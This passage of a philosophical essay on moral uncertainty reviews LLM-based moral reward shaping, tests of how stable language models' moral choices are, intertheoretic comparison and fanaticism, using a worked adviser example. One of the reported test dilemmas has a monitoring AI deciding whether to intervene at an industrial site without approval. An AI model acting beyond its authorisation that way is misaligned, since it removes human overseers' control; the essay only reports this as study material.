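Both approaches require a designer to write each theory's scores by hand, which is impractical outside a small grid. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) instead used language models to generate these scores for single choices. They trained a separate model for each of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, using examples labelled with that theory. They then divided each model's scores by their standard deviation and averaged them, giving each theory equal credence. However, for the utilitarian examples, crowdworkers had judged only the well-being of the person described, not of everyone affected. The deontology model's score was its probability that an act is permissible, which measures the model's confidence rather than how serious a wrong would be.

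Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, extend the idea to agents that act over many steps. They first train an agent on its practical task alone. Then they describe each situation in words to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and prompt it to reason separately from five outlooks: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. Under each outlook, the model assigns each action a degree of belief that it is the one to take. They use a formula to combine the five sets of beliefs into an extra reward, known as a shaping reward, and train the agent again. A penalty for departing from its original behaviour keeps the agent from forgetting the task.

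The formula uses Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability in which belief can be assigned to a set of possibilities without being divided among them. Suppose one outlook gives the adviser some reason to disclose and no reason to do anything else. A belief of 0.5 could be assigned to "disclose" and the remaining 0.5 to the set "disclose, ask or stay silent". The belief that disclosure is best is then 0.5, and the belief that it is not best is 0, because no evidence counts against it. In probability theory, a probability of 0.5 that disclosure is best would imply a probability of 0.5 that it is not. Dempster–Shafer theory can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence.

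Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their beliefs, discarding contradictory combinations, and rescaling the rest. Suppose a second outlook puts 0.6 on "ask or stay silent" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted among all three options. The 0.6 contradicts the first outlook's 0.5 on disclosure, so the adviser discards their product, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and divides the remaining weights by 0.7. The belief in disclosure is then 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29, the belief in "ask or stay silent" is 0.43, and 0.29 stays uncommitted.

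Dubey and colleagues give up most of this flexibility by prompting the model to assign a number to each single action and make the numbers add up to 1, so they are ordinary probabilities. Dempster's rule then only multiplies the probabilities and rescales them, as a Bayesian would with independent pieces of evidence and a uniform prior. If the model assigns three actions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under all five outlooks, the combined probability of the first action is 0.97. That confidence would make sense if the five answers were independent, but answers from one model probably share many errors, as the adviser's two intuitions may.

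Multiplication also lets any outlook rule out an option by assigning it 0. If one outlook assigns 0.9 to disclosing, 0.1 to asking and 0 to silence, and another assigns 0, 0.1 and 0.9, only asking remains, with a combined belief of 1. Dubey and colleagues use a refinement by Xiao, designed for combining sensor readings, that averages the sources before applying Dempster's rule. In this example, it lowers the belief in asking to about 2 per cent. It also gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others. This is sensible for thermometers in the same room, because one that disagrees with the rest is probably broken. A moral outlook that disagrees with four others may also be mistaken, but it may be the only one that takes account of a neglected group. The method does not include credences in the outlooks, which could express a considered judgement about which is the case.

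Like My Favourite Option, it depends on the probability that an action is best, not on how much is at stake. An outlook with 90 per cent confidence that an action is slightly wrong has the same influence as one with 90 per cent confidence that it is an atrocity.

### How the trained agents behaved

In the first of two simulated tasks, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk. On the way it should comfort five crying babies and avoid waking six sleeping ones. In the second, a car drives along a five-lane road for 300 steps. It should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible, and rescue elderly women who are trapped in traffic, which it does by driving through their positions. Dubey and colleagues compared their agent with one that had only the practical reward, one with a moral reward written by hand, and one with human feedback simulated by a program that followed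 ethical rules.

In the milk task, the agent with the handwritten reward did best. It gained a point for each crying baby it comforted and lost one for each sleeping baby it woke. The language model's advice led to better results than the simulated human feedback, but the model was sometimes bad at spatial reasoning. Its output would state that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking the baby was wrong, and then recommend going right, although going up would also have brought the robot closer to the milk.

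In the driving task, the handwritten reward gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane. The agent trained on this reward rescued the most women but changed lanes and crashed far too often. With simulated human feedback, the agent rescued about 10 women and had about 4 collisions. The agent trained on the language model's advice rescued more than 10 and balanced rescues and safe driving better, though it had more collisions than the agent with only the practical reward.

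Dubey and colleagues also tried a majority vote, the highest belief and the average belief, each in place of their formula. Over 50 test runs of each, their formula did best on most of the moral goals but not on lane changes, and its advantage varied with the task. Among the language models, GPT-4o-mini did best overall, and an agent advised by Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of the two Llama models they tried, did not consistently achieve the practical goal of the milk task.

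The comparison with handwritten rewards is limited because the experiment does not show how those rewards would perform after tuning. A designer who saw a car crash in pursuit of 400 points would lower that number and try again. The experiment also does not show that people would endorse what the agents did. Dubey and colleagues propose asking people as a next step, and until then they recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes activities.

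### Whether a language model's moral scores are stable

A reward has to be consistent. If the model that assigns the reward scores the same situation differently when a designer rewords the description, the agent will learn from the wording as well as from the moral features. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three dilemmas. In the first, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a leak and must decide whether to intervene without approval. In the second, a model decides whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to tell a bank customer about data policies directly or only provide a link.

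Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma, all with the same facts and figures, at five levels of seriousness. They ran each of the 25 versions 100 times. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one dilemma. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's consistency in one dilemma did not predict its consistency in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for overall coherence on the leak dilemma and 0.21 on the bank dilemma.

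These decisions were yes-or-no, so a small shift in an underlying score can reverse a close one. Numerical scores might therefore be steadier. Libert and colleagues also stress that three dilemmas are a small sample. On the other hand, their paraphrases kept every relevant fact, and inputs in a real deployment would vary more.

Dubey and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to 0. This makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike, but it does not reduce the variation caused by rewording the prompt. They also describe every situation with the same template, so the scores may look consistent throughout training and still reflect the template's wording. More training does not average out such an error, and the agent learns to maximise a reward that contains it.

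The models responded better to changes in the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, the frequency of the action moved almost entirely in one direction as the stakes rose, or hardly moved at all. This is some reason to trust a model more when it compares two versions of the same harm than when it weighs one kind of consideration against another, which is mostly what moral uncertainty involves.

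A Bayesian agent could treat a language model's score like an intuition, as evidence with an error rate. The designer can estimate part of the error by asking for the same score under many wordings, and then check whether the spread could change the decision. At a credence of 0.6 in W, asking the client stays the best option as long as disclosure scores below −8 on D. The adviser could therefore act on the model's scores if they ranged from −45 to −15 across wordings, but would need a better source if the range extended to −5. Even a narrow range would show only that the model is consistent, because it could give the same wrong score under every wording.

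## Whether different moral theories share a scale

The adviser's calculations under MEC have assumed that a point on the duty theory, D, is worth as much as a point on the welfare theory, W. Let k be the number of W points that a D point is really worth. If the client is unreachable, the adviser can only disclose the secret or stay silent. Disclosing then gains 10 points if W is true and loses 30k if D is true, so it is the better option when the credence in W is above 30k / (10 + 30k):

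| k | Credence in W needed to disclose |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

At a credence of 0.6, the adviser should disclose if k is 0.1 and stay silent if k is 1 or 10, so MEC yields no answer without a value for k.

### What a theory's scores leave open

The gaps between a theory's scores can represent how it ranks lotteries. On D, for example, asking the client is as bad as a lottery with a 1 in 15 chance of disclosure and a 14 in 15 chance of silence, because both score −2. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a ranking of lotteries meets certain consistency conditions, outcomes can be scored so that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected score is higher.

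These numbers are unique only up to a positive linear transformation, so replacing every score CW with k × CW + c, with k positive, leaves the ranking the same. If k is 10 and c is 0, asking scores −20 on D and disclosure −300, and asking is still as bad as one chance in 15 of disclosure. Only k can affect which option MEC selects. Fixing k in the same way would require a ranking of lotteries between, say, disclosing if W is true and staying silent if D is true, which neither theory provides.

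Bayes' rule does not supply k either. Multiplying D's scores by ten changes none of its verdicts, so an intuition that disclosure is wrong is equally likely whatever k is. Dividing every option's expected choiceworthiness by the credence in W shows what the choice depends on:

CW_W(a) + R × CW_D(a), where R = k × (credence in D) / (credence in W)

With all three options available, the adviser should disclose if R is below 1/7, ask if it is between 1/7 and 3, and stay silent if it is above 3. Evidence changes the odds but not k. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in D and a k of 1 has the same R as someone with a credence of 0.25 and a k of 2. They make the same choices now and will keep doing so if they update on the same evidence with the same likelihoods. An observer therefore can't tell from their choices among these options which of them considers D more probable and which considers it more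 serious.

### The case against comparison

MacAskill and colleagues call the main sceptical argument the arbitrary unit argument. If a moral theory consists only of a ranking of options and lotteries, then whoever writes down the numbers chooses the size of its unit, and there is no fact about k. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, because at least one of the rival theories is false, it is unclear what could make a claim about their relative stakes true.

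Sceptics also point to pairs of theories with no obvious conversion rate between their units of value. Utilitarians and prioritarians both care only about welfare, but it isn't clear whether prioritarians value benefits to the badly off more than utilitarians do, or value benefits to the well-off less.

Even where a natural conversion rate exists, it can have strange results. Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Suppose average happiness starts at 1, and a unit of average happiness under average utilitarianism is worth a unit of total happiness under total utilitarianism. The policy is then a gain of 6 billion under total utilitarianism and a loss of one half under average utilitarianism. Under MEC, a person should support the policy unless she thinks average utilitarianism is more than 12 billion times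 as likely as total utilitarianism. Hedden argues that no other conversion rate would help, because the average view would then dominate for small increases in population and the total view for large ones.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that an implausible decision is not evidence against the comparison between theories that led to it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of expected value, but nobody would infer that destroying the planet would have been less bad if Teller was right. This is a good answer to Hedden's example, though it does not show where conversion rates between theories come from.

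MacAskill and colleagues also argue that scepticism rules out too much, because some comparisons between theories seem easy. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count seem to agree on how good it is to save a human life. People also understand the claim that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it an abomination. A sceptic could say that this claim only describes where James and Jane each rank extramarital sex among other wrongs. MacAskill and colleagues answer that hedging would then make no sense in cases where it seems plausible. That answer will not persuade a sceptic who rejects hedging because it requires such comparisons, but the example of the two utilitarians is harder to explain away.

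### Using what the theories have in common

Sepielli and the philosopher Jacob Ross proposed using the points where theories agree to put them on a common scale. In Sepielli's version, one finds three options whose differences in value have the same ratio under both theories, then treats those differences as equal in size across the theories.

This leads to contradictions, as MacAskill and colleagues show with a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length in years. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if rescued. The utilitarian and the prioritarian agree that rescuing the second is as great an improvement as rescuing the first. The improvement is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so a prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points. If Annie and Betty are 64 instead, the two still agree that the rescues are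 equal improvements, but each improvement is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, for the prioritarian, so a prioritarian point is worth about 17 utilitarian points. Sepielli later gave up the proposal because of this problem.

The adviser would face the same difficulty. W and D rank disclosure, asking and silence in opposite orders, so the adviser would have to match them on options that involve no secret. Suppose curing a headache scores 1 on W and 0.1 on D, while curing a serious illness scores 10 on W and 5 on D. On both theories, two cures of the same kind are twice as good as one. Matching the theories on headaches makes k equal to 10, while matching them on illnesses makes k equal to 2. At a credence of 0.6, the adviser should stay silent if k is 10 and ask if k is 2.

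Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for agreement in the content of theories instead of their numbers. In his example, Clara is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is valuable too. She has credence p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in a theory that values both. If nothing in her doubt concerns the value of pleasure, she can use a unit of pleasure as the common unit. She measures beauty in amounts that the second theory counts as equal to one unit of pleasure, and calculates

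EV(O) = pleasure(O) + (1 − p) × beauty(O)

This approach can give the adviser a value for k if D also counts welfare. Suppose that disclosure brings a benefit worth 10 on W, and that on D the breach is four times as bad as the benefit is good. D's score of −30 could then be the sum of 10 for the benefit and −40 for the breach. The benefit is worth 10 on both theories, so k is 1. If on D the breach is instead 31 times as bad as the benefit is good, the −30 is the sum of 1 and −31, so one D point is worth 10 W points and k is 10. A believer in D could say which ratio is right without considering W, since it depends only on how D weighs welfare against confidences.

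If D gives welfare no weight, it has nothing in common with W that could serve as a unit. The adviser might still connect them through a third theory on which both welfare and confidences matter, if a unit of welfare is worth as much on it as on W and a breach is as bad on it as on D. But several such links can conflict. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone divided among three theories. A unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on the first, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on the second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on the third. No single scale can give each good the same value on every theory. Tarsney holds that such a person needs some belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes a good has the same value on different theories unless something explains the difference,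 which sceptics deny.

Tarsney concedes that groups of theories with enough in common may turn out to be few and small, but he also allows for rough comparisons. For example, someone may be unsure between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to people below a welfare threshold. Even if nothing in the second theory explains the extra weight, it plausibly gives benefits to those people at least as much weight as utilitarianism does, and at most twice as much. That range settles many choices. When theories share no content, a person may have to fall back on Tarsney's coarser version of My Favourite Theory. An adviser whose D ignores welfare would then disclose at a credence of 0.6.

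### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues think there is a scale of choiceworthiness independent of any particular theory. They imagine a woman who believes that her family's welfare counts for more than strangers' welfare, and then comes to think that everyone's counts equally. She might decide that family ties never added any value, or that she ought to regard everyone as family. The two resulting theories rank every option and lottery in the same way, but more seems to be at stake on the second, which MacAskill and colleagues call an amplified version of the first. They argue that the difference is real because the theories give different reasons why it is good to save a life, and because different reactions are fitting. Disappointment fits the first change of mind, since her family has lost a special value, while a sense of connection with strangers fits the second.

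MacAskill and colleagues draw on a debate about mass to explain how such theories can differ. If every object in the universe were twice as massive, the ratios between their masses would stay the same. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that this would be a different universe, because mass is a property that each object has in itself. MacAskill and colleagues treat choiceworthiness as the same kind of property of options. On their account, a comparison between W and D is true because of how much choiceworthiness the options would have if W were true and how much if D were true.

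On this view, "D" names a family of theories, one for each k, and the adviser has to divide the credence of 0.4 among them. Bayes' rule could then help if some evidence is more likely on one k than on another. Intuitions about how serious a wrong is might provide such evidence, though verdicts about what to do don't. The adviser could ask whether betraying a confidence, if D is true, would give someone reason to feel much worse than withholding help would if W is true.

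Such intuitions may not establish much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether theories that agree on every option and lottery are rivals, and how anyone could get evidence for one over the other. Sepielli suggested using blame as the common measure. MacAskill and colleagues reject this too, because a person's temperament alone may dispose her to blame less under a demanding theory, and because a utilitarian decides whether to blame someone by the effects of blaming, which need not match how wrong the act was. They prefer a version based on how much blame would be fitting, but think it cannot explain where exact degrees of blameworthiness come from.

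The proposal also depends on a view about the nature of morality. MacAskill and colleagues assume moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and they find it odd to accept moral facts while doubting that moral properties exist. *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law* concludes instead that comparisons across theories are impossible if realism is true, but possible in principle if moral truths are based on the standpoint or reasoning of agents, as moral constructivism holds. An adviser who is unsure about realism may therefore also be unsure whether k exists.

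### Working back from judgements about what to do

Ross also proposed deriving comparisons between theories from judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty. For example, if it is appropriate to follow a theory with a credence of 0.1 over one with a credence of 0.9, then at least nine times as much must be at stake under the first theory. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Stefan Riedener has endorsed this approach.

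Suppose the adviser considers the case where the client is unreachable and judges disclosure and silence equally appropriate at a credence of 0.9 in W. Then 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 30k, so k is 3. This value also settles cases the adviser has not considered. Asking is better than silence above a credence of 0.5, and disclosure is better than asking above about 0.95. If the adviser also feels sure that it would be right to ask at a credence of 0.3, the two judgements conflict and the adviser has to change one of them. This consistency test works even if W and D have no content in common.

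MacAskill and colleagues object that the proposal reverses the order of explanation. Kate has a credence of 0.2 in Singer's view that she has strong obligations to the very poor. People who think she should donate think so because much more seems to be at stake if Singer is right, whereas the proposal infers the stakes from the judgement that she should donate. Tarsney adds that the method leaves the comparisons unexplained. A defender could answer that they need no explanation, because a comparison between theories only summarises how a person is prepared to trade one against the other. But then k only reflects the adviser's attitudes and cannot be used to correct them. The method does not help an adviser who has no firm judgement about any similar case, and one who is reckless about confidences will end up with a small k.

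### Putting probabilities on k

If the adviser doesn't know k and averages over a probability distribution for it, the result depends on which theory's scale is held fixed. In the same way, the professor's threshold for disciplining the student depended on which error's badness she held fixed.

Suppose the adviser thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, whichever theory is true. With W's unit held fixed, the mean of k is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.05. Disclosure scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 × 5.05 = −54.6 and asking scores about −0.4, so the adviser should stay silent. With D's unit held fixed, each W point is worth 1/k D points. Since 1/k is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1, its mean is also 5.05. Disclosure now scores 0.6 × 10 × 5.05 − 0.4 × 30 = 18.3 and asking scores 17.4, so the adviser should disclose.

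Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* gives a simpler example. Someone can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. She is evenly divided between counting each individual equally and counting an elephant as a quarter of a human because it supposedly has fewer neurons. (The essay notes that the neuron count behind this fraction is wrong.) If she sets the value of helping the human at 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 0.5, an average of 1.25. If she sets the value of helping the elephants at 1, helping the human is worth 0.5 or 2, again an average of 1.25. Whichever option she uses as the unit, the other option seems better.

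The problem does not arise if her doubt is factual. Suppose she is certain that only the amount of pleasure matters, knows that a human would enjoy 1 unit, and thinks that two elephants would enjoy either 0.5 or 2. The elephants' expected pleasure is 1.25 units, and pleasure means the same thing in both possibilities. Two moral theories have no such common unit, and the essay on Reducing Suffering concludes that the moral version of the problem has no solution. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* accepts that some ways of averaging are inappropriate but denies that the problem affects the Moral Weights Project, an effort to compare the importance of different species' welfare. It therefore helps to separate out the factual part of a doubt. If the adviser is partly unsure how much distress a breach would cause the client, that part of the doubt has a common unit and can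 go into the calculation as usual.

If there is a universal scale, the moral part has an answer too, but the adviser needs more than a distribution for k. The same distribution can arise from doubt about how much W's points are worth on the universal scale, from doubt about D's, or from both:

| Doubt is about | Value of a W point | Value of a D point | Disclose | Ask | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
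| D only | 1 | 0.1 or 10 | −54.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| W only | 10 or 0.1 | 1 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Both equally | 3.16 or 0.316 | 0.316 or 3.16 | −10.4 | 4.9 | 0 |

In each row, k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, but the best option is silence in the first row, disclosure in the second and asking in the third. An adviser who has always been sure how much welfare matters, and doubts only how serious a breach is, should use the first row. Without a universal scale, nothing determines which row is right, and averaging over k only makes an arbitrary choice of unit harder to see.

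### Deciding without a settled scale

A Bayesian can still report the values of k for which each option is best:

| Credence in W | Disclose if k is below | Ask if k is between | Stay silent if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 and 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 and 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 and 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 and 27 | 27 |

An adviser with a credence of 0.6 who is confident only that k lies between 0.25 and 4 should therefore ask, and does not need to choose a value or a distribution for k. At any credence, the highest k at which the adviser should ask is 21 times the lowest, so the recommendation can hold even when the adviser knows little about the scale.

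MacAskill and colleagues suggest a similar rule for theories that leave some values incomparable. One option is more appropriate than another if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on every coherent way of filling in the missing comparisons. Applying this rule to k requires limits on k's range. If every positive k is allowed, the rule reduces to dominance, which cannot rank any two of the adviser's three options. The accounts of comparison can supply limits even if none gives an exact figure. For example, the adviser may find it absurd that a breach of confidence on D could matter less than a mild headache on W.

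The range is less helpful when there is no compromise option. If the client is unreachable and the credence in W is 0.6, disclosure is better than silence when k is below 0.5 and worse when it is above. An adviser who can say only that k lies between 0.25 and 4 therefore cannot rank the two. The adviser could wait until the client can be reached, look for further comparisons that narrow the range, or accept that neither option is more appropriate than the other.

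Even then, the adviser should not pick a new k for each choice. Gustafsson showed that rules without comparisons between theories can lead to plans that are worse on every theory, and changing k can do the same. Suppose the client is unreachable on Monday, and the adviser uses a k of 0.1 and discloses the secret. On Tuesday the adviser could break a promise to do a favour, which would score 12 on W and −2 on D. The adviser now uses a k of 10 and declines, because 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 10 × 2 = −0.8. Together, the two choices score 10 on W and −30 on D, whereas keeping the secret and doing the favour would have scored 12 and −2. Using any single k on both days would have ruled out the worse pair, so an adviser who has to choose a k on Monday should keep it on Tuesday.

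## Whether a small credence in very high stakes should decide

Even if moral theories share a scale, one theory's scores may be so large that it decides the choice even when its credence is small. Suppose the client is unreachable, so the adviser can only disclose the secret or stay silent. Disclosure has so far scored −30 on the duty theory, D, so it is the better option only when the credence in the welfare theory, W, is above 0.75. If disclosure scores −3,000 on D instead, the threshold rises to 3,000 / 3,010, or about 0.997. An adviser who is 99 per cent sure of W should then stay silent, because disclosure has an expected score of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 3,000 = −20.1.

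Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with very low credence determines a choice because the stakes it assigns are very large. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) compares such a theory to a mugger who promises to create an astronomical amount of value in return for someone's wallet. Unless the victim's credence in the promise falls as fast as the promised amount grows, the mugger can name an amount so large that handing over the wallet maximises expected value.

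### Infinite stakes

Some people think certain norms are absolute, which suggests a score of minus infinity for breaking them. Any credence in D, however small, then rules out disclosure. But an adviser who decides to stay silent might still let the secret slip. Any chance of this gives silence an expected score of minus infinity too, so MEC no longer favours it over disclosure. Tarsney calls this problem "Pascalian paralysis" in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*.

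Opposed infinite demands are a worse problem. If the adviser also has some credence in a rescue theory, on which helping the third party has infinite positive value, the expected score of disclosure is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Baker thinks many people face this problem with every option they have, in which case MEC gives them no recommendation. MacAskill and colleagues concede that MEC fails unless someone solves this problem.

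An agent could instead subtract each option's probability of infinite disvalue from its probability of infinite value, and choose the option with the largest result. Baker objects that this rule ignores everything finite. An agent following it would choose a tiny net chance of infinite value, even with enormous suffering almost certain, over a guaranteed astronomical but finite good. Another proposal uses surreal numbers, which extend ordinary arithmetic so that an infinite quantity minus itself is zero and half of it is less than the whole. This makes the expected score defined. But even a millionth of an infinite quantity is larger than any finite number, so a theory with infinite stakes would still outweigh all theories with finite stakes.

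### A formal definition of fanaticism

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism mathematically and tests whether several decision rules are prone to it. In its example, a firefighting robot can reach only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains a collapsed person. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is a 50 per cent chance that they have already escaped. Going left scores −1 on utilitarianism and −10,000 on a duty-based theory, while going right scores −2 and −1,000. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which favours going left, and 0.01 in the duty-based theory. Under MEC, going left scores −100.99 and going right scores −11.98, so the robot goes right. With these scores, any credence in the duty-based theory above 1 in 9,001 would send it right.

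Szabo and colleagues call a set of theories dominant if a rule ranks the options the same way using only that set as it does using all the theories, but ranks them differently using only the others. A single case of dominance need not be objectionable. For example, if two theories with equal credence cancel out exactly, a third with a credence of 0.01 may reasonably break the tie. A rule is k-fanatical, for some credence k below 0.5, if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, one could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would be dominant. A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

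| Rule | How it scores an option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Credence-weighted average | Pascalian |
| Maximin | Lowest score on any theory | Pascalian |
| k-trimmed mean | Average after dropping the theories with the highest and lowest scores, up to a credence of k at each end | Fanatical only for credences above k |
| Highest median | Credence-weighted median | Not fanatical |

The median avoids fanaticism but ignores stakes. If one theory has a credence above 0.5, its scores are the medians and no other theory has any influence. At a credence of 0.6 in W, the adviser should therefore disclose, regardless of whether disclosure scores −30 or −3 million on D. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem a serious drawback, and they suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. But with trimming, the recommendation can change suddenly when the credence in a theory passes k. If k is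 0.1 and disclosure scores −3,000 on D, the adviser should disclose when the credence in D is 0.10 and stay silent when it is 0.11.

Trimming also has a less obvious fault. The rule drops whole theories, and it may drop a theory for one option while keeping it for another. Suppose k is 0.1 and an agent has to choose between options A and B:

| Theory | Credence | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
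| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.4 | 100 | 99 |
| Third | 0.1 | 200 | 98 |

A is better than B on every theory. But the third theory gives A its highest score, so the rule drops that theory for A, and the remaining scores average 45. The rule drops nothing for B, so B wins with an average of 49.4. Removing exactly 0.1 of the credence from each end, and splitting a theory's credence where necessary, would correct this.

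The result about MEC shows that for any credence, some possible theory has high enough stakes to determine the choice, but it does not show that anyone should have that much credence in such a theory. Szabo and colleagues also assume a shared scale, so the duty-based theory's 10,000 represents a real difference in stakes. They object that society would not trust a robot that ignored widely held views. The objection is good when credences represent public support, as the robot's do, but weaker for an individual whose credences concern which theory is true.

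### Accepting the result

MacAskill and colleagues reply that small probabilities of enormous stakes are also a problem for factual uncertainty, and that the best solution there will probably be the best one for moral uncertainty. Perhaps no solution is needed, because such probabilities sometimes do determine what we should do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for this view. Suppose a doctor can either cure one patient chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of curing all of them. Patients cured by the second treatment would be slightly healthier than those cured by the first. Each patient has the same chance of a cure either way, and would benefit more from being cured by the second treatment, so the second seems better, although it will almost certainly help nobody. The argument assumes that an option is better overall if it is better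 for each person, that it does not matter who receives a benefit, and that "better than" is transitive. The argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism, since someone who cares about average welfare, and thinks there is a limit to how well a life can go, could accept it.

Fanaticism also has strange consequences for gambles whose results have no upper limit. Suppose a gamble is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each result adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every result is finite. Someone who maximises expected value would exchange any result for another turn at the gamble, even for a fee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who value gambles in this way will sometimes pay to avoid information and make a series of choices certain to turn out worse than an alternative.

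How often a Bayesian has to accept fanatical verdicts depends on the prior. Suppose the adviser divides the 0.4 credence in D among versions on which disclosure scores −30, −300, −3,000 and so on, and gives each version r times the credence of the one before. The expected loss from disclosure is then

12(1 − r) × (1 + 10r + (10r)² + …)

If r is 0.05, the loss is 22.8 points, compared with 12 for the original version alone. If r is 0.1, every version adds the same 10.8 points and the total is infinite. Intuitions about which acts are wrong hardly help to determine how fast these credences should fall, just as they hardly help to determine the scale between theories. An adviser could choose a small r to avoid a fanatical verdict, but would then be adjusting a belief to suit a decision.

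### Limiting the scores

Another reply is to put an upper and lower bound on every theory's scores. Baker objects that some credible theories have no bounds. On a view that adds up everyone's welfare, another happy person improves the world by the same amount however many there already are. The philosopher Bradley Monton gives the example that helping one more orphan matters just as much as helping each of the others. MEC is still open to fanaticism if someone has any credence in an unbounded theory, even if she prefers a bounded one.

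Bounds also lead to extreme caution when a great deal of good is possible. Suppose saving n lives is worth 100n / (n + 1,000), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. A 50 per cent chance of saving 100,000 lives is then worth 49.505, while a 49.5 per cent chance of saving any larger number is worth less than 49.5. A person who used this scale would therefore choose the first option even if the second could save ten billion lives.

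Variance normalisation limits the influence of extreme scores without bounding them, but Baker argues that it makes MEC unacceptably insensitive to stakes. Under this method, when the adviser can also ask for consent, making disclosure a hundred times worse on D raises the credence in W needed for disclosure from 0.68 to only 0.69. Voting and most forms of bargaining also limit the influence of high stakes, but they have a similar drawback.

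### Ignoring small credences or changing the attitude to risk

An agent could instead treat any credence below some threshold as zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that any threshold is arbitrary and that the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. With a threshold of 0.001, a theory with a credence of 0.009 counts, but the agent ignores it if they split it into ten equally likely versions. Ignoring small credences can also violate dominance. If Jane's credence that animals matter is below the threshold, she has no reason to prefer the risotto to foie gras that she would enjoy equally.

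A driver who ignores a small risk of a fatal accident on every trip will probably have one if she makes enough trips. Repeatedly ignoring D is different because it increases the possible loss without making that loss more likely. If D has a credence of 0.001, the chance that D is true is still 0.001 after 1,000 breaches of confidence, but if it is true, the adviser has committed 1,000 grave wrongs.

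A risk-sensitive rule changes how much weight probabilities get. The cautious rule that weights the better result by the square of its probability raises the threshold for disclosure at −3,000 from 0.997 to 0.998. Caution therefore makes improbable grave wrongs more influential. It reduces the influence of improbable benefits, but a large enough benefit can still make up for the reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Buchak's theory remains fanatical as long as scores are unbounded and a higher probability always gets more weight.

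All of these replies have serious drawbacks. Accepting the result seems most defensible when the credence rests on real arguments and the stakes are finite, as with a credence of 0.01 in D. It is much less attractive when someone has invented a theory's stakes to make that theory decide the outcome.

### Absolute prohibitions and uncertain violations

People who think a norm may never be broken, whatever the benefit, still need to decide what to do when an act might break it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. The first is that any risk of a violation makes an act wrong, but then almost everything is wrong, since nearly any act could break a forgotten promise. The second is that an act is wrong only if it is certain to violate the norm, in which case the norm hardly ever applies. The third is that no benefit can justify an act whose probability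 of violating the norm is above some threshold t.

It is hard to justify any particular value of t. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a further problem about how risks add up. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots him. Suppose it is right to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but absolutely prohibited to kill people who endanger others innocently. Suppose also that t is 0.1 and each skier independently has a 0.08 chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier is then permissible, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 0.15. Judging each shot separately would avoid this, but with the odd result that a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet would need to use two.

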